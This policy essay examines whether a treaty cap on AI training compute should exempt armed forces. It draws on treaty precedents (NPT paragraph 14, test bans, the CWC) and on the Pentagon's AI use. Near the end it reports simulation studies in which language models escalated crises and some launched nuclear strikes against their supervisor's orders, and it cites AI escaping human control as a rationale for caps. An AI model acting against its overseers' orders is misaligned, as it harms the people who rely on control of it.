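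The scheme's design suits its civilian scope. The organisation would examine a country's laws and regulators, so it would seldom need to enter a data centre, and governments might join more readily if military computing never came up. However, a country could hold a certificate, import as many chips as it liked, and let its army train a model of any size. This matters less than it would under a cap, because the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues sets standards for civilian industry and doesn't depend on everyone in the world staying under a limit.

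In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. An international agency would monitor how each country regulated its most advanced AI developers. A separate agreement would stop countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

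Belfield's proposal mainly distinguishes countries with approved regulation from countries without it. A group of allied states would continue some training above any given level. A training cap that exempted militaries would have quite a similar result, except that Belfield proposes this openly and would give the work to a joint project instead of several national militaries.

### Why existing rules leave defence out

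The European Union's AI Act applies its military and national-security exclusion regardless of who does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The exclusion also covers a system that nobody sells or operates in the Union if its output is used there only for military or national-security purposes. A European army could therefore use the results of an American system without bringing that system under the Act.

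The EU AI Act excludes military and national-security systems mainly because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble cites this provision and adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military systems, particularly where lethal force is involved.

Neither reason applies well to a training cap. The EU lacked the authority to regulate its members' national security, but states negotiating a new treaty can limit their own armies as much as they choose. The law of armed conflict restricts how an army may use a weapon, but it has no rule about how much computation an army may use to train a model. If a cap exempted military training runs, no other body of law would limit them.

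The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, because the organisation's 1949 statute excludes defence from its work. Under the same article, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and its democratic institutions.

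The defence exclusion was more or less automatic, but the national security one was a choice, and it leaves a state free to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The condition that exempt activities comply with international law has some value in a human-rights treaty, because other human-rights law still protects people an agency spies on. The same condition would have almost no effect in a training cap, because a 10^27 FLOP training run breaks no existing rule of international law.

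The UN General Assembly drew a similar line in its first resolution on AI, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text. The preamble limits the resolution to AI systems "in the non-military domain". This limit probably helped secure consensus on a document that was mostly about sustainable development, and the UN already had separate forums for weapons. That December, the Assembly adopted another resolution, on AI in the military domain. Neither resolution binds states, so they are weak evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty, but they suggest that diplomats leave military AI out when they want broad agreement quickly.

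### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A treaty cap would need national laws to implement it, and one American bill suggests how such a law might treat the government's own computers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which has not become law. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

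The bill also lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence. The magazine Reason reports that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, even for internal use. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. A military cyber unit would want a model with that hacking ability, so it matters a good deal whether the ban applies to the government.

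Sanders and Casar don't say in their public summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* whether "person or entity" covers the armed forces or other parts of the federal government. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and an entity would face the "corporate death penalty", which only makes sense for a company. Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards.

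American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to challenge a patent under a particular procedure. Congress can override the presumption by defining the word more broadly or otherwise making its intention clear. Unless the bill's wording does so, a court would probably conclude that the Pentagon may train above 10^25 operations during the pause. Adding "or entity" might widen the ban, but the penalty for entities suggests that the sponsors had businesses in mind.

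An older case, *Nardone v. United States* (1937), supports the other side. The Supreme Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose a message without the sender's permission applied to federal agents. Courts usually presume that general laws do not bind the government, but the Court reasoned that this presumption is weaker when a law is meant to prevent wrongdoing and acts on officials instead of on the state itself. A lawyer could make the same argument about an officer who trains a forbidden model. But the Court also wanted to avoid depriving the government of its established powers, and judges would probably count national defence among them.

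Congress faced this choice with nuclear weapons, and the AI bill's sponsors compare their penalties to those for developing such weapons unlawfully. The Atomic Energy Act defines "person" to include every government agency except the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's warheads at the time. The Act thus bound the rest of the government and stated the exception openly. A similar definition in the AI bill would cover the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and Congress would have to name any laboratory it wanted to exempt.

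Even if the bill doesn't apply to federal agencies, it could restrict them through their contractors. A contractor is a legal person, and the government depends on contractors for much of its advanced computing. The Pentagon might be free to train a model above 10^25 operations with its own staff, while the private company that runs Lawrence Livermore could face prosecution for doing the same work on El Capitan.

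## How earlier treaties treat military activity

Some earlier treaties exempt military activity, others exist to limit it, and a few bind the armed forces but restrict what inspectors may see. One possible explanation is that exemptions depend on the harm a treaty addresses. Armed forces seem to get them when they contribute only incidentally to that harm, as warships do to marine pollution, and seldom get them when the treaty targets a military capability. If so, the case for exempting the military from a cap on AI training depends on what the negotiators think the cap is for.

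### Treaties that leave military activity out

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, has the simplest exclusion. Under Article 3, the convention is "applicable only to civil aircraft, and shall not be applicable to state aircraft" (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). State aircraft are those "used in military, customs and police services", so an airliner carrying troops may count as one. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, records a complaint by the international pilots' federation that states did not apply Article 3 uniformly. The federation was worried about crews who fly a state aircraft on what looks like an ordinary civil flight.

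Governments still have some duties towards civil aviation. When they make rules for their state aircraft, they must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft", and their military aircraft may not enter another country's airspace without permission. They may close parts of their own airspace for military reasons, but they must tell other countries where these areas are and keep them to a reasonable size. Other states can accept the exclusion of military aircraft from the treaty partly because they can keep foreign military aircraft out of their airspace. They would have no such protection against an AI model that a foreign army had trained.

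MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, similarly excludes any "warship, naval auxiliary or other ship" that a state owns or operates, while it is on non-commercial government service. Each state must still ensure that these ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations. Foreign port inspectors can't check this, because the convention's inspection rules don't cover excluded ships.

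A state can apply a treaty to its navy even if the treaty exempts warships. American law exempts a military ship from MARPOL's garbage rules only if the ship has unique military requirements and can't fully comply for technical or operational reasons. The military department that runs the ship decides whether it qualifies.

### Military emissions

The climate agreements left out less military activity than people often suppose. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries. On the day they adopted it, the members of the UN climate convention also agreed to leave out of national totals the emissions from fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international journeys and from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" (UNFCCC 1997). States were to report both separately. Other emissions from military operations still counted towards the total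 of at least one of the countries involved.

The Pentagon wanted a blanket exemption for military operations and training, which no other American agency supported. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified government documents, the United States pushed for military exemptions at Kyoto because the Pentagon insisted, despite the State Department's concerns. *National security and climate change* (2022) quotes the archive's Burkely Hermann, who concluded from the documents that the resulting exemptions were narrower than journalists had claimed.

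An internal American fact sheet, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), supports Hermann's reading. It lists domestic operations and training among the emissions that would count towards the national total. The official reason for the exemption was that no country should hesitate to join a peacekeeping mission for fear of exceeding its limit. The quantities at stake were also small, since the fact sheet's figures imply that the Defense Department used about 1.4% of the country's energy. The United States never ratified the protocol.

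When states adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, American officials said privately that it had no provisions on military compliance either way, according to The New Republic. The automatic exemption was gone, and each government could decide whether to cut its military emissions. Few governments report these emissions properly. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) found that only six countries gave separate figures for both main categories of military fuel use in 2025: Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Cyprus. The United States submitted no inventory, and China, India and Saudi Arabia declared no military emissions.

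The reporting guidelines also let governments combine figures to protect military information. A government can report emissions from military aircraft under transport and those from bases under other buildings, where nobody can separate them from civilian emissions. Kinney and colleagues give an estimate that armed forces and their suppliers produce 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but outsiders had to calculate it from incomplete data. A training cap that made reports on military chips voluntary would probably produce similar gaps, and secret agencies have much more reason to hide their chips than their fuel use.

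### Paragraph 14 and submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards contain the exemption most like one that armed forces might request under a training cap. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty doesn't forbid other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), therefore provides a procedure for taking material out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity".

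The state first tells the agency about the activity. It has to make clear that the use won't break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material won't go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

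The IAEA has little room to object. Its agreement covers matters such as timing and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". According to *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew 2023), the agency's director general had proposed that its board of governors approve each arrangement. Members of the drafting committee objected that the NPT allowed these military uses, so no country should be able to block one because it disliked the purpose.

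This rule was looser than the agency's earlier one. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the system of the 1960s, under which states could not use the agency's assistance to further "any military purpose". That restriction still applies to material and equipment the agency supplies.

No state had used paragraph 14 by 2023, according to Mayhew, so nobody knows how well it would work. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain may provide the first test, and the matter was still on the IAEA board's agenda in September 2026 (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and a single reactor core holds enough for many bombs.

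An equivalent clause for chips would let an army take 10,000 H100-equivalents out of inspection for a year if it declared their number and promised to respect the cap. The clause would be a weaker safeguard for chips than for uranium. When nuclear fuel comes back, inspectors can try to measure it, although this is harder with used fuel, and a shortfall would suggest that the state had diverted some. Chips would come back unchanged, so inspectors couldn't tell by counting them how the army had used them.

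### Treaties that limit armed forces

Arms-control agreements restrict military activity rather than exempting it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Under Article V, no such ship over 35,000 tons could be "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. This wording covered private shipyards and foreign orders as well as the navies, so a government couldn't avoid the limit by using a contractor.

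The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a self-judging clause. Article XXII allowed a country to suspend most of its obligations during a war that "in its opinion affects the naval defence of its national security". But the country had to be at war and had to notify the other parties, and other governments could see for themselves whether it was at war.

No inspectors checked ships under the Washington treaty. A battleship's exact weight is easier to hide than the ship itself, and in the 1930s Italy built cruisers that exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. Navies also shifted their competition to cruisers, because the treaty limited their individual size but not their number. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set totals for the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

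The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, is the nearest precedent for a training cap. It prohibited "any underground nuclear weapon test having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries could test as often as they liked up to that limit. Like a training cap, the treaty limited the size of each experiment as a proxy for limiting what the experiment might produce.

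The size of a nuclear test was difficult to measure because each country had to estimate the other's tests from seismic waves, and the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the American method overestimated Soviet yields. The two governments had anticipated some of this uncertainty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

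In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty then allowed inspectors to place a cable near the weapon and measure the shock wave directly when the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The testing country could restrict the signal so that it didn't reveal the weapon's design. The treaty took effect in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. Since two nuclear rivals allowed this at their test sites, the secrecy of the work would not be enough to justify an American or Chinese refusal to let inspectors near a military data centre.

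The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but Article III exempted peaceful explosions. Both countries had considered using nuclear explosives for mining and canal building. Since a peaceful nuclear explosive can be the same device as a bomb, the exemption would have let either side run a large weapons test and describe it as engineering. They closed this gap in 1976 with a separate treaty that set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions, which avoided the need to prove what an explosion was for.

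START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Inspectors visited missile bases and could count the warheads on a selected missile. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still see that there were no more than the declared number. Although such counts were enough for START, they would not be enough to verify a training cap.

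The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", so it exempts neither military nor civilian explosions. The treaty is not in force because, of the 44 states that must ratify it, eight have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres after a suspicious event. The inspected state could restrict access to sites of up to four square kilometres each, up to a total of 50 square kilometres.

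The nuclear test ban doesn't cover computer simulation. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and spent heavily on computers that could model ageing warheads. The supercomputer El Capitan is a recent product of that programme. The US weapons laboratories may therefore resist a cap on AI training partly because an earlier limit on their work made them dependent on computing.

### Permitted purposes

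The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind armed forces but allow them some work with the same substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 requires each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

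The reference to quantities makes the rule much easier to check. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must declare the sites that make more than small laboratory amounts and open them to inspection. An army can therefore make a little sarin to test gas masks, but it can't justify a hundred tonnes. Inspectors have also spent years at military depots verifying the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

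The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test but no inspectors. It forbids agents of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no numerical limit, and a limit would be less meaningful than it is for chemicals because a laboratory can grow more anthrax bacteria from a small sample, just as easily as a trained AI model can be copied. A small stock is therefore only weak evidence of defensive intentions.

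Defensive research can also look exactly like the early stages of a weapons programme. Scientists need a pathogen to test a vaccine against it, and they may want to modify it to find out whether an enemy could defeat the vaccine. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government described all of this as defensive. Some arms-control specialists thought the bomblet, at least, broke the convention, which bans delivery equipment designed for hostile purposes and makes no exception for research.

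The Soviet Union hid a huge offensive programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. When anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992. A permitted purpose is a poor basis for an exemption when nobody can inspect the work. A defensive purpose would be just as hard to verify for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because the same model can help repair a system or attack it.

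### Treaties that keep the duty but limit inspection

The CWC also has the most developed rules for inspecting secret sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The convention's executive council can, by a three-quarters vote, block a request it considers frivolous or abusive. The inspected state can't refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see, under rules known as managed access.

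The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict the analysis of samples and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It also permits "logging off of computer systems and turning off of data indicating devices". Shutting off computer access is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data centre it would conceal much of what they had come to check.

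A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. It might let inspectors take a sample outside a building whose contents are secret. The host can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, but the inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site for most of that time. As far as public records show, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so managed access at a suspected secret weapons site remains largely untested.

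In the United States, section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 says that the President, acting alone, may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The law doesn't change the United States' obligations to other members. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, and a state can't use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty. A President who refused a challenge inspection would probably put the country in violation, whereas a state using a treaty exemption would be acting lawfully, but inspectors would be kept out in both cases. If Congress passed a similar law to implement a training cap, China would have to assume that American military sites might be closed whenever an inspection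 mattered most.

The United States obtained an exclusion in the treaty text itself when it agreed to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which took effect there in 2009. The protocol gives the agency more information and access to more places. The IAEA developed it after inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared sites. The American version doesn't apply where it would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to associated places and information. In practice, the American government decides which activities qualify, and it can also use managed access to protect them.

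The standard protocol for states without nuclear weapons has no such exclusion. These states can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that would help others make weapons, but the agency must still be able to make the checks it needs. The protocol doesn't exempt military bases, and Iran, which was then applying it voluntarily, allowed inspectors into its Parchin military complex twice in 2005.

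### Do exemptions follow the harm?

The table compares these treaties and adds the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Does its main rule bind armed forces? | Can international inspectors visit military sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | No, apart from a few duties | No |
| MARPOL | No, apart from reasonable efforts | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, through national totals, with two exclusions | No |
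| Montreal Protocol | Yes, through national supply | No |
| NPT, five nuclear-weapon states | No | Only where the state agrees |
| NPT, other states | Yes for weapons, no for submarine fuel | Yes, apart from material under paragraph 14 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | No |
| Threshold Test Ban | Yes | Yes, under the 1990 protocol |
| START | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes, with managed access |
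| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (not in force) | Yes | Yes, with managed access |

The proposed pattern fits most of these cases, but partly for a trivial reason. A naval treaty that exempted navies would have limited almost nothing, so the Washington treaty is weak evidence of whether governments would accept limits on a technology that civilians also use. The conventions on chemicals, germs and nuclear material are better evidence, and the nuclear case fits the pattern worst.

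The NPT targets a military capability but lets five states keep it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They qualify as nuclear-weapon states because each had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon" or another nuclear explosive before January 1, 1967. These states may not help others get nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but their armed forces can keep their arsenals in the meantime. They also have no general duty to accept safeguards. The preamble to Britain's agreement with the IAEA, published by the UK government (2018), attributes that duty only to states without nuclear weapons. The American exclusion from the Additional Protocol is therefore a weaker precedent, because the United States was offering access that the NPT had never required.

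The NPT, however, exempts particular countries rather than military activity as such. An army in any of the more than 180 other member states is bound as firmly as a civilian laboratory. The treaty suggests that the most powerful states can sometimes keep a capability that everyone else has to give up, whatever the reasoning behind the rule. That is a precedent for exempting the United States and China from a training cap, though other states would probably object, as many have objected to the NPT.

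Paragraph 14 fits the pattern less well. A state could make bombs from the uranium in a submarine reactor, so that uranium isn't incidental to the spread of nuclear weapons. States accepted the exemption because the NPT banned only nuclear explosives and some of them wanted to keep naval reactors as an option. They tolerated a serious gap in inspection to preserve a military use they considered legitimate.

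Some treaties also bind armed forces that cause only a small part of the harm. The Kyoto Protocol counted most military emissions. The Montreal Protocol has no general military exemption, although armed forces used halons, a group of ozone-destroying gases, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft. It limits each country's production and imports, which restricts the supply to every user without inspecting military bases. Industrial countries stopped making halons by 1994, except for any essential uses the parties might approve, and the Pentagon built up a reserve of existing and recycled gas. Chip controls could work the same way, because a limit on what factories deliver would also limit what armed forces can get from their suppliers.

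### Where a training cap fits

Although governments have a small share of AI computing, a military exemption could weaken a training cap more than exempting military fuel use weakens an emissions treaty. Emissions add up across a whole country, so a treaty that exempts 1% of them can still reduce the other 99%. A training cap exists because a single run above it might be enough to cause a disaster. If so, the military share of the world's chips matters much less than whether any one military site could carry out such a run. El Capitan could easily exceed the lowest proposed cap.

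The classification also depends on why each government supports the cap. Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop anyone from creating an AI system that escapes human control, and a military's model could escape as easily as a company's. They expect others to support the cap because of different concerns, including mass unemployment, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and AI capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence. A government worried mostly about jobs could exempt the military, but one worried about its nuclear deterrent would want the cap to apply above all to its rival's armed forces. Governments with different motives might therefore agree on a FLOP limit and still disagree about the exemption.

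*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares limits on AI with both arms control and environmental protection. Unrestricted AI development carries a risk of human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons might, while limiting it could mean giving up economic benefits, as environmental rules often do. Finke expects that governments that strongly believe in the danger would care less about sovereignty, and cites the NPT's inspections as an example of how much governments have accepted. The example is weaker for the United States and China, the governments that matter most here, because they were among the five that didn't have to accept those inspections.

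If a training cap is meant to prevent loss of control, it should bind armed forces, as some earlier treaties do. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty are the best model, because they set one limit for military and peaceful explosions, which outsiders couldn't reliably tell apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a way to inspect military sites without exposing everything in them. But the United States and the Soviet Union could go on developing nuclear weapons under the test limit, and most armies had little use for chemical weapons by 1993. A low training cap would keep armed forces from building new general-purpose models that they might want for tasks ranging from intelligence to logistics, so they would have a stronger reason to seek an exemption than they had under any of these treaties.

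## Whether a cap that exempts the military still limits training

Governments would mostly defend a military exemption on security grounds, while opponents would mostly attack it on safety grounds. The security case rests on four claims: a rival may cheat, so a prudent state needs some training of its own outside the cap; armed forces and intelligence agencies need the most capable models; military models do little harm because they are narrow or well guarded; and inspectors who checked military computers would learn secrets. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others, and the claim about secrets doesn't support letting a government train above the cap.

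### Insurance against a cheating rival

Scher and colleagues, who oppose any exemption, name secret projects by member states as one of the two main threats to their proposed agreement, along with countries that never join. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities for AI probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they saw what was at stake. At worst, a leader who suspected a secret project would have to either tolerate it or abandon the agreement and try to build the same thing first. A state with its own lawful programme would be in less danger of falling behind while it decided.

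But its rival would want the same insurance, and both would then do openly what each had feared the other would do in secret. A capped state would also have some protection already, because it would keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that decided to break their agreement could therefore move quickly, but so could the country that caught it. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days. The state that responded might still lose ground to a rival that had spent a year secretly improving its methods, which is a reason to spend money on finding such projects early.

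Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. An exemption would make this clue less useful, because leading researchers could openly take jobs at an exempt laboratory and outsiders wouldn't know whether their work stayed within any limits the exemption set.

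### Armed forces and company-built models

A good deal of evidence from the United States supports the claim that defence needs frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that opens by citing a presidential order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The department's staff have also adopted commercial models very fast. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said about 80,000 of them were using generative AI when Trump's second term began, on "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models, and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about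 half a million ‘power users’*.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February a custom version of ChatGPT for the platform. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August, in special versions for defence staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, had already noted plans to run Grok on classified networks in January. In all these cases a company trained the model and the Pentagon uses it. Much less is public about which models China's armed forces use.

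The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, showed how uncomfortable this dependence can be. Claude was deeply embedded in military systems, including work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

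On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by also requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

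The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On October 13,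 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the litigation was continuing in November.

In April the appeals court had also refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to have judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war. If American judges defer this much over a contract, they would probably defer at least as much when the government said a training run was for national security.

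Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that the Pentagon had meanwhile moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other companies' models and that the rest should follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He thought the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. After the break with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others signed Pentagon contracts (Gizmodo, *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*).

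Joel Thayer, a supporter of the Pentagon, argues in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A government that agreed with him might well want models that no company could restrict, and an exemption would let it train them itself.

But the Pentagon has tried making its own models, and GenAI.mil largely replaced them. Michael's solution to the Anthropic problem was to buy from several companies, all of which train at the frontier. An exemption limited to the government's own staff and computers would therefore give the Pentagon much less than it has now. To avoid that loss, the exemption would have to cover most of the leading American AI companies.

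How much a military needs frontier models also depends partly on what its rivals have. If a cap bound China's armed forces too, the best lawful model would be the frontier for both sides. Most proposals would also let armies keep running the models they already have. Much of what people do on GenAI.mil is office work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents and email integration, which a larger training run would not supply. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, is worried about a shortage of computing and wants models no bigger than each task requires.

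The need looks more convincing in hacking, where a slightly better model may find a flaw before the other side repairs it. Gizmodo mentions reports that the administration was warming to Anthropic again after the company released Mythos, a model known for its ability to break into software. But even in hacking, the advantage comes from being ahead of the rival, and an exemption shared by both governments can't put both of them ahead.

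### Narrow, well guarded or secret

Some military models are narrow. A system that picks out missiles on a radar screen can't write software or plan a campaign, and most such systems would probably fit under even the lowest proposed cap, so they would need no exemption. Large, general models would need one, and armed forces increasingly want to use those as well. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect defence contractors to build frontier models into military tools, because several contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to do so.

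Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, also expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. They describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five commercial language models played national leaders in simulated crises, while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. All five tended to escalate at the start, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, models with stronger reasoning were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Both studies were simulations using models that nobody had adapted for military command, so failure rates in real systems could be quite different. The results also have more to do with how an army uses a model than with the model's size, but they suggest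 that putting a company's model on a military network won't make it behave better.

A weapons laboratory has guards, cleared staff and networks cut off from the internet, so a thief would probably find it harder to steal a model there than from a company. Guards are less useful against insiders. Barnett notes that ordinary training puts copies of a model on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and that a developer could extract a model from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider. A government might also deliberately copy its exempt model to other agencies without its rivals knowing where the copies went.

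The Pentagon shows little sign of intending to be more cautious than the companies. In his January strategy, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system does and what its developers intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was accepting some loss of control to move faster. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Michael said the department would match the pace of the American AI industry, which a cap would be meant to reduce.

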